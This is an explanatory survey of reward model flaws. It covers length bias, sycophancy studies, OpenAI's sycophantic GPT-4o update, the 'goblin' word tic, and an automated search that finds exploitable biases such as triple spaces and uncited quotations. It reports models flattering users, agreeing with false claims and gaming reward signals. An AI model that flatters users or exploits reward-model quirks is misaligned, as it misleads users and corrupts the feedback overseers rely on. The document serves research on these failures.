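By 2026, some strong reward models had the opposite problem. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 100 solutions to each problem, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. They asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

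The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If wordiness made no difference, the first two columns would match.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
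| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the classic length bias. It could not distinguish the correct solution from the wrong one when they were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct one when that one was much longer. The four newer models were good at identifying the correct solution when it was concise and noticeably worse when it was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% when it was verbose.

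Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but they did not train the same model with and without the curation. The test also does not show that ODIN, FiMi-RM or post-hoc calibration causes the problem. A small model wrote the verbose solutions, so some may have deserved lower scores because it introduced mistakes or clumsy passages. Still, all four newer models shifted the same way, and the researchers narrowed the gap in each by removing a length-related direction from its internal activations.

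These results are compatible with the positive correlations between length and score that Fein and colleagues found in recent reward models. Those correlations come from a varied benchmark, where longer answers may score higher because their content is better. In the maths test, the final answer stays the same and only the explanation gets longer.

Corrections that aim for zero correlation between score and length are a problem for a model like Skywork-Llama-8B. Its scores rise with length overall, so such a correction would lower the scores of long answers even though the model already penalizes verbose ones. A correction fitted across many prompts may also fail when a developer uses best-of-N to choose among answers to a single prompt.

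### Whether length is a spurious feature at all

Most of these corrections treat any effect of length on the score as an error. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that this is right, because people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and users sometimes ask for detail.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, develop this objection. They split an answer's quality Q into two parts:

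Q ∝ D + H

D is desirability, the probability that the evaluator would accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-4 compare its normal answers with altered versions. One version repeated the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and it won less than half the time. Verbose answers full of loosely related detail also won less than half the time, although they contained about as much measured information as the normal answers. When the researchers asked for more detail, the new answers contained more information and usually won, while concise answers usually lost. They conclude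 that length affects the judge mainly through the information that longer answers carry.

The triple-paste result is good evidence that this judge does not simply count words. It is weaker evidence about trained reward models, which the study did not test, and DeBERTa's maths results suggest that some of them are much cruder. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, since an irrelevant digression can be hard to predict too. Even so, a correction that removes every effect of length would probably also remove some credit for useful detail.

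According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and co-authors (2025) observed that corrections for length often go too far and harm later performance. Zhao and colleagues describe Bu and co-authors' alternative, in which a component analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward to suit it. This makes sense because a request for a phone number calls for a much shorter answer than a request for an essay.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, define length bias more precisely, as a reward model's preference for a longer answer whose content is no better than the shorter one's. To detect it, they make counterfactual pairs by rewriting answers at different lengths while trying to keep the meaning fixed. If the reward model reverses its choice in more than half of the comparisons with these rewrites, they treat the original preference as biased. They then train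 on pairs that match in length, so that only the content can explain the label.

Fein and colleagues set a similar target for their maths test. Length should make no difference to the score once correctness is held fixed, though scores may still be related to length overall. The objections above do not apply to this target, because a longer answer can still score higher when it is right and the shorter one is wrong.

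The target is easiest to apply in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. For open-ended advice, correctness has to include all the useful content, and it is hard to cut an answer to a third of its length without losing some of it. The target may also be too strict. Someone who wants help with a simple maths problem could reasonably prefer a 171-word answer to a 477-word one, so a small penalty for padding is not clearly a mistake when both answers are correct. The penalty is a mistake if it is large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

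## Sycophancy: when agreement scores higher than truth

Unlike padding, agreeing with a mistaken user usually makes an answer wrong. A reward model that favours agreement can therefore make a policy less truthful as well as more flattering.

Perez and colleagues reported an early sign of the problem in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave language models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for instance on politics or philosophy. Larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, according to the summary by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human preference judgments caused this.

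Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, so they could examine the reward model behind one of its products, Claude 2. They began with five finished assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. Three of their measures come up again below:

- Feedback sycophancy is the difference in how positively an assistant comments on a text when the user likes it and when the user dislikes it.
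- Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user offers a tentative opinion about the answer. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27%, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure".
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often an assistant repeats a user's wrong attribution of a famous poem without correcting it. The researchers used only poems that the assistant could attribute correctly when asked.

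In a fourth test, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These results come from trained policies, which could have become sycophantic at any stage of training. The rest of the study looked for the source of the sycophancy in the preference labels and the reward model.

### Agreement in the preference labels

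Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments. For each pair, GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. (An appendix gives the number as 24.) One feature was how well the answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the human's choice from these comparisons:

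P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the strength of that feature's effect. The regression starts by assuming that every α is close to zero, so a feature needs clear evidence to get a large α.

The regression, which used a short list of describable features, predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. This small gap is a good reason to take the regression's individual effects seriously.

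The effects are small. If two answers differ in only one feature, that feature raises the probability that one is preferred from 50% to at most about 56% (an α of about 0.24). Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not the top one in every version of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. An answer that agrees with a mistaken user therefore gains from matching the user's views but loses from being untruthful, and the regression alone doesn't show which effect is larger in a given case.

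The agreement feature is also broader than sycophancy. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, an answer without meat matches the user's preferences better and should win. The regression partly accounts for false beliefs, because it compares answers at the same level of truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4. But it has no similar way to separate flattery from doing what the user asked.

### A test with 266 misconceptions

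To study agreement that is clearly wrong, Sharma and colleagues next collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from either TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, or a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels based on how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. In every prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

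The researchers compared three kinds of reply to a user's false claim. A bare correction said only that the claim was wrong, an explained correction also gave the reasons, and a sycophantic reply agreed with the user and argued the case convincingly. To make the sycophantic replies as persuasive as possible, the researchers sampled 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used a related reward model to pick the best.

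The Claude 2 reward model scored sycophantic replies above corrections that gave no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic replies scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is more striking, but it is weaker evidence of sycophancy. A bare correction is short and gives the user little, while the sycophantic reply is detailed and was selected as the best of thousands of candidates. A reward model with no preference for agreement, but with the length bias that Singhal and colleagues found, might produce much the same result. The explained corrections are a fairer comparison, although the researchers describe the best-of-4,096 step only for the sycophantic replies.

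The 45% figure rests on only about 15 misconceptions, if the eight difficulty levels are of similar size and the hardest therefore contains roughly 33. The misconceptions in that level are also the ones Claude 2 was most likely to accept as true. Its reward model may have made the same factual mistakes, in which case it would have scored the wrong reply higher whatever the user believed.

People had similar trouble. Sharma and colleagues showed each pair of explained correction and sycophantic reply to five crowdworkers, who had no internet access. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers expected them to be more reliable than the user who believed the claim, because they had no stake in it. More labels of the same kind would not necessarily fix the reward model, since non-experts can't consistently recognise a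 well-argued falsehood.

### Optimisation had mixed effects

Sharma and colleagues found that answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy both fell as they increased N in best-of-N sampling. They drew 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. If the reward model favoured sycophancy across the board, this stronger optimisation should have made the answers steadily more sycophantic.

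They also built a comparison from the same reward model. Before each conversation, they inserted a user request for truthful answers and a reply in which the assistant agreed to give them. With this addition, best-of-N consistently selected less sycophantic answers than it did without it. The weights were identical in both cases, so the reward model seems to have been capable of favouring truth more than it did by default.

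The researchers repeated the comparison on the misconceptions, using 4,096 replies from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. For about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model still chose a sycophantic reply. An ideal judge, which always picks a truthful reply if there is one, would have chosen a sycophantic reply for about 25%, presumably because none of the 4,096 candidates was truthful. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

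Feedback sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy both increased during the reinforcement learning run that produced Claude 2, although best-of-N had reduced mimicry sycophancy with the same reward model. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, and Sharma and colleagues left the cause to future work.

Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must be partly responsible. The researchers argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained the habit away, which did not happen. That is fair, but it supports only the conclusion that the reward model sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one and did too little to discourage the behaviour. The study does not show that it rewarded sycophancy in general.

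### Questions the reward model can already answer

The results on the hardest misconceptions didn't show whether the reward model favored agreement with the user or just couldn't identify the correct answer. In 2026, Fein and colleagues separated these explanations by first having a reward model score every option on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They kept only the questions on which the correct option scored highest. They then added a line such as "I think the answer is 12" to the user's message and scored the options again.

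The table shows how often each reward model scored the user's suggestion highest.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Every reward model favored a mistaken user's answer on more than 23% of the questions it had previously gotten right. This is better evidence of sycophancy than the misconception test because only the user's opinion changed. It also covers strong recent reward models, such as AllenAI-Llama-8B, which favored the wrong suggestion more than half the time.

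The filter matters because a user's opinion can be useful evidence. If a reward model can't identify the right answer among four options, and users are right more often than chance, it should give some weight to what the user thinks. Counting those cases as sycophancy would exaggerate the problem. In a second analysis, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest the right answer to questions that the reward models had got wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B switched to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while Skywork-Qwen-8B switched 35% to 57% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B also switched more often to users' wrong answers. When Fein and colleagues tried a simple repair, they could not remove the harmful agreement without losing some of the helpful agreement.

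The filter is not perfect, because the correct option can come first by a small margin or by luck. Suppose a reward model's scores amount to a 40% belief in the right option and 20% in each of the other three, and that users are right 70% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. If a user suggests a wrong option, its probability rises to 64% and the right option's falls to 18%. Switching would then be reasonable, even though the test counts it as a failure. A target of 0% is therefore strict for questions on which the reward model was unsure.

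Chance probably explains part of DeBERTa's result. DeBERTa followed the user's suggestion about 60% of the time, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. It switched away from the correct answer in 40% of the cases where the user had endorsed it, so its original preference for that answer must have been weak. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Skywork models' results, because they usually kept the correct answer when the user agreed with it.

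The rates also varied by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B sided with a wrong user on 51% of maths questions but only 12% of questions from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. Four of the five reward models did worst on maths. One possible reason is that they had to judge an answer with no working, so even a correct choice may have been closer to a guess.

These results cover short questions with one right answer. Flattery about a poem or a business plan may follow a different pattern. Fein and colleagues also did not test what a policy would learn if trained against these reward models.

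### How often the preferred answer is wrongly agreeable

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, whose paper is the source for the summary of Perez and colleagues, reassessed the preference labels. They object to measures that treat all agreement as a fault. A model should agree with a correct claim and respect a genuine preference, so they define sycophancy as agreement where the context calls for correction or resistance.

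They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Sharma and colleagues had used the first dataset, HH-RLHF. The second, Chatbot Arena, contains votes from the public, and the third, Community Alignment, contains choices among four answers by annotators in five countries. An AI grader classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation.

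The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last row counts only agreement that the grader considered inappropriate.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
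| Gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the labels contain some pressure towards agreement, but it is local and often occurs where agreement is appropriate. In all three datasets, people favoured the more agreeable answer when the user's factual claim was valid. They also tended to reject answers that wrongly contradicted the user. In Chatbot Arena, the grader found that only the losing answer contained unjustified pushback in 6.3% of pairs, and only the winning answer did in 2.2%.

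For invalid claims, raters' preference for agreeable answers depended heavily on the dataset and the topic. When the claim was about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, the preference also varied with the user's manner, from about 22 points in favour of the more agreeable answer for valid claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement, to slightly negative for invalid claims from users who invited criticism.

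The researchers suggest that some of this comes from the task. Chatbot Arena voters pick the answer they like, while the Community Alignment project was designed to study people's values and may encourage more careful judgment. This is plausible, and new instructions to labellers similarly removed the preference for length in the summarisation study. However, the datasets contain different kinds of claims, and three members of the team helped create Community Alignment, which comes out best.

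### Comparison with earlier studies of the labels

Bhattacharjee and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that human feedback teaches models to flatter, but the effect they found is close in size to the one Sharma and colleagues found. Among HH-RLHF pairs in which one answer was more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. In Sharma and colleagues' earlier regression on the same dataset, no single feature raised an answer's chance of winning above about 56%. The figures are not directly comparable, because only the regression held other features constant, but both point to a modest preference for agreement.

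Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found a small but significant effect for social sycophancy, which is excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. In four datasets, preferred answers showed more of it than rejected answers, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary. In separate work on advice about personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice, which gives developers a reason not to remove the sycophancy.

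The studies disagree about what a modest preference means. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the gap in inappropriate agreement is at most 2.3 points. But in about 85% of HH-RLHF pairs, either both answers or neither agreed inappropriately, so those pairs can't teach a reward model anything about the difference. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, it won 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. By this measure, the labels in two of the three datasets favour inappropriate agreement, even if the relevant pairs are a minority.

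A reward model can also learn sycophancy from examples where agreement is appropriate. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model that favours agreement will fit the labels about as well as one that favours truth. The egg example showed the same problem with length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset with many valid claims could reward validation for the right reason and still teach a reward model to associate agreement with reward in general. They propose balancing the data with enough cases in which the user needs correcting.

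Even a small preference for agreement in the labels could still matter, since a slight imbalance in favour of length led to much longer answers on WebGPT. The researchers examined the labels but didn't train a reward model on them, so we don't know from this study whether the same happens with agreement.

The measurements are also somewhat uncertain. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. But when two other AI models graded the same preference pairs, they matched the first grader's choice of the more agreeable answer only 54% and 61% of the time. All three graders found a positive gap in every dataset, so the overall direction looks reliable, but the figures for narrow groups, such as invalid moral claims, are less certain.

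### Agreement written into a rubric

The same team tested whether an AI judge could introduce sycophancy without any human labels. The question matters for methods like the one in DeepSeek-V4, where a model scores answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

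For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on an average of 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites. Training with a neutral judge gave 37.9%. The copy trained to emphasise the value was more sycophantic in all 20 pairs, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at about six percentage points.

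This is direct evidence that a reward signal can make a policy more sycophantic, since the two rubrics were the only planned difference within each pair. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values whose rubrics were likely to favour agreement. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can increase sycophancy, but not how often they do.

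### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI by mistake released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company rolled out the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

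OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), who blogs about software and AI, called this explanation "relatively thin". He welcomed the much more detailed second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May.

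According to the second post, OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the resulting model. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

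Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on it probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest answer scores 0.86 and the flattering one 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. Only the weights have changed, and the thumbs signal may still be useful for spotting real failures.

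Thumbs ratings could also make sycophancy worse than ordinary preference labels do, because they come from the person whose belief, plan or poem is under discussion. The crowdworkers who judged replies to the misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues were not personally involved, and even they sometimes preferred the sycophantic reply. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, so the user may never see a more honest one.

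### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

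The test results were good, but the testers were uneasy. The company released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were unlikely to catch this problem. They measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so higher approval could mean either that the model was better or that it had learned to please users. A useful check needed a measure that flattery can't improve, such as whether the model corrects a user's false claim.

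OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would revise how it collects and uses feedback, with heavy weight on users' long-term satisfaction.
- It would explain updates to users more openly, including small ones, and list known limitations.

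The first of these deals most directly with what went wrong. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but it still measures whether users are pleased, and someone who never learns that the advice was bad may stay satisfied for a long time.

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI called its account of the cause an "early assessment", and neither post contains the data needed to check it. The company did not publish the weights of the reward signals before and after the update, sycophancy scores for the two versions, or figures from the A/B tests. It did not say whether it had trained a reward model on the thumbs data or used the ratings in some other way.

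It is even slightly unclear whether using the thumbs data was new. In the first post, OpenAI described using these ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it said the April update had introduced an additional reward signal based on them. Both can be true if the company had previously used the ratings at another stage of training, but it did not explain the difference.

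The most important omission is an ablation, an experiment that repeats the training with one change left out. If OpenAI had retrained the update without the thumbs signal and the sycophancy had disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the signal contributed to it. Without this test, another change could have contributed as much. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a short user profile before the question raised GPT-4o's rate of inappropriate agreement from about 28% to 46%, without further training. Those profiles were synthetic and unusually explicit, so real memories probably have a smaller effect, but they could have added to any effect of the new reward signal.

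## Concepts and words that earn reward by being present

Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user believes. A concept exploit is cruder, because a topic, word or surface pattern can raise the score regardless of what the answer says about it. Researchers measured this kind of error in text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews, before anyone applied the idea to reward models.

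### A shortcut in text classifiers

If most of the reviews that mention food in a training set are positive, a classifier can reduce its errors by treating any mention of food as praise. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* with training reviews that praise burgers and salsa, and a new review that calls a Thai steak "overdressed and underwhelming". The classifier labels the new review positive, although the words "Thai steak" never appeared in training.

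The error can spread from burgers to steak because language models represent related words similarly. Zhou and colleagues compared a classifier's internal representations of words associated with size, colour and style in Amazon shoe reviews, such as "small", "sizing" and "9m" for size. Words for the same concept clustered together, so when the classifier learns to associate one of them with a label, the association can extend to the others.

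To measure the shortcut for a concept C, the researchers defined a quantity called Bias@C. With two labels, positive and negative, it is:

Δ₁ = accuracy on positive reviews that mention C − accuracy on positive reviews that don't

Δ₀ = accuracy on negative reviews that mention C − accuracy on negative reviews that don't

Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

Here is a made-up example for food:

| | Mentions food | Doesn't mention food | Difference |
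|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on positive reviews | 97% | 93% | +4 |
| Accuracy on negative reviews | 84% | 92% | −8 |

Bias@C is 4 − (−8), or 12 points. It would be about zero for a classifier with no shortcut and negative for one that treated food as a sign of criticism. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, overall accuracy barely reveals the problem, because the gain on positive reviews offsets half of the loss on negative ones. Accuracy is 90.5% when the review mentions food and 92.5% when it doesn't.

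With DistilBERT, a small language model, Bias@C was 12.07 points for music in IMDB film reviews, 11.56 for style in the shoe reviews, 3.42 for food in Yelp reviews, and close to zero for price. As in the made-up example, the classifier's accuracy on film reviews with and without music differed by less than three points.

Bias@C compares different reviews, so it could partly reflect how hard they are to classify. A negative film review that mentions music may praise the soundtrack before it criticizes the plot, which would make it harder to classify even without a shortcut. To partly address this, Zhou and colleagues took each concept, removed the training reviews that mentioned it and had the less common label, and retrained the classifier. For food in CeBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, Bias@C rose from −0.71 to 14.94. For service on Yelp, where only negative mentions remained, it fell from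 2.44 to −3.85. These changes show that the classifier can learn the shortcut from an imbalance in the labels. But for music, Bias@C fell from 12.07 to 8.25 even though only positive mentions remained, so some of the original figure may have another cause.

The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut by masking the ten words most strongly associated with each concept, but the average size of the bias fell only from 4.90 to about 4.4 points. A list of forbidden words does little against this shortcut because people can express a concept in too many ways. The average bias fell to 2.74 when the researchers had ChatGPT write the missing kind of review, for instance by adding a sentence about poor food options to a complaint about a zoo. Average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept also rose slightly.

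### From classifiers to reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues later tested reward models on the Yelp, IMDB and Amazon data. A reward model can plausibly learn the same shortcut, since it is also trained to predict a label. But its label compares two answers rather than describing a single text, so a fixed bonus for mentioning food cancels out if both answers mention it. The exploit matters most where an answer can easily include or omit the concept, as with a choice of metaphor.

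*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a reward model that favored answers containing the keyword "AI". GPT-4.1-mini answered 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF twice with similar content, once with the keyword and once without it. The reward model gave the answers with "AI" an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the others, and scored them higher in 76.9% of pairs. Several outside reward models more often preferred the answers without the keyword, so better writing in the "AI" versions is unlikely to explain the difference.

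### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The goblin case involves a similar preference in a widely used product. OpenAI first noticed it in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked it to include both words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

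Creature words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the reason was the personality's system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world.

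OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

This comparison holds the task fixed, but the answers weren't constructed to differ only in whether they mentioned a goblin. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The figure also counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much a goblin changed the reward. Even if the reward responded only to playfulness, the policy could still learn to add goblins, much as a reward for useful detail can teach it to write longer answers.

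### How the habit spread, and why GPT-5.5 still had it

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but when OpenAI tracked words such as "goblin" during training, their use increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same weights produce the answers in both conditions, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have strengthened the habit:

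1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the highly rewarded answers contain creature words.
2. The policy starts to use these words more often.
3. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The next round of training makes the words more common still.

Mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data fit this loop. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It did not report how much of the increase came from reused data and how much from the reward itself.

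In March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI's remedy for Codex was a system prompt instruction that GPT-5.5 not mention goblins, gremlins and several other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This suppresses the words without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

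### What kind of grader favoured goblins

Press reports disagree about the source of OpenAI's "reward signal". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes it to high rankings from human evaluators, while The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem* attributes it to a model designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's post confirms neither account.

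The score may have come from a reward model trained on human preferences. In that case, labellers may have enjoyed the goblins, or may have preferred playful answers that happened to contain them. It may instead have come from a language model that graded answers against a written description of the personality. There might then be no preference labels, and the bias could come from the grader's own associations with the word "nerdy". A developer would need new preference pairs to fix the reward model, but could try rewriting the description to fix the language model's grading.

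OpenAI also did not publish an ablation. It both removed the reward and filtered the data, so if goblins appeared less often in a later model's output, readers could not tell which change had mattered more.

### An automatic search for biases

The goblins came to light partly because one researcher happened to notice them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tried to find such preferences systematically, before anyone trains a policy on them. They define a bias as a feature that a reward model favours and a more trusted judge does not. For a feature A, they measure two quantities on counterfactual pairs:

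R(A) = average of [score of the answer with A − score of the answer without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with A

J(A) counts a tie as half. The feature is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the judge in place of human raters because they would have cost much more.

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as medical questions and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had a language model write prompts for each. The search then had four steps:

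1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model receives several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences.
3. A third model adds each proposed feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the edited and unedited answers.
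4. The researchers keep the features that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least. A language model proposes variations on these, and the testing starts again.

In the second step, the researchers reversed the scores and asked the language model for features of the low-scoring answers, which were really the high-scoring ones. This steered it towards features that people might dislike. They didn't tell it that they were looking for reward model biases, because it might have repeated biases from its training data.

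As a check, they applied the counterfactual test to seven formatting features that earlier researchers had examined. On a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also favoured lists, by an average of 2.30 points compared with 0.02 on the mixed prompts. A reward model can therefore have a strong preference on one topic that does not show up in an overall average.

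### What the search found

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters that then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. When Wang and colleagues tested them on new prompts, ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of these. Each range covers the results from three editing models.

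| Added feature | Topic | Average gain in score | Judge preferred the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
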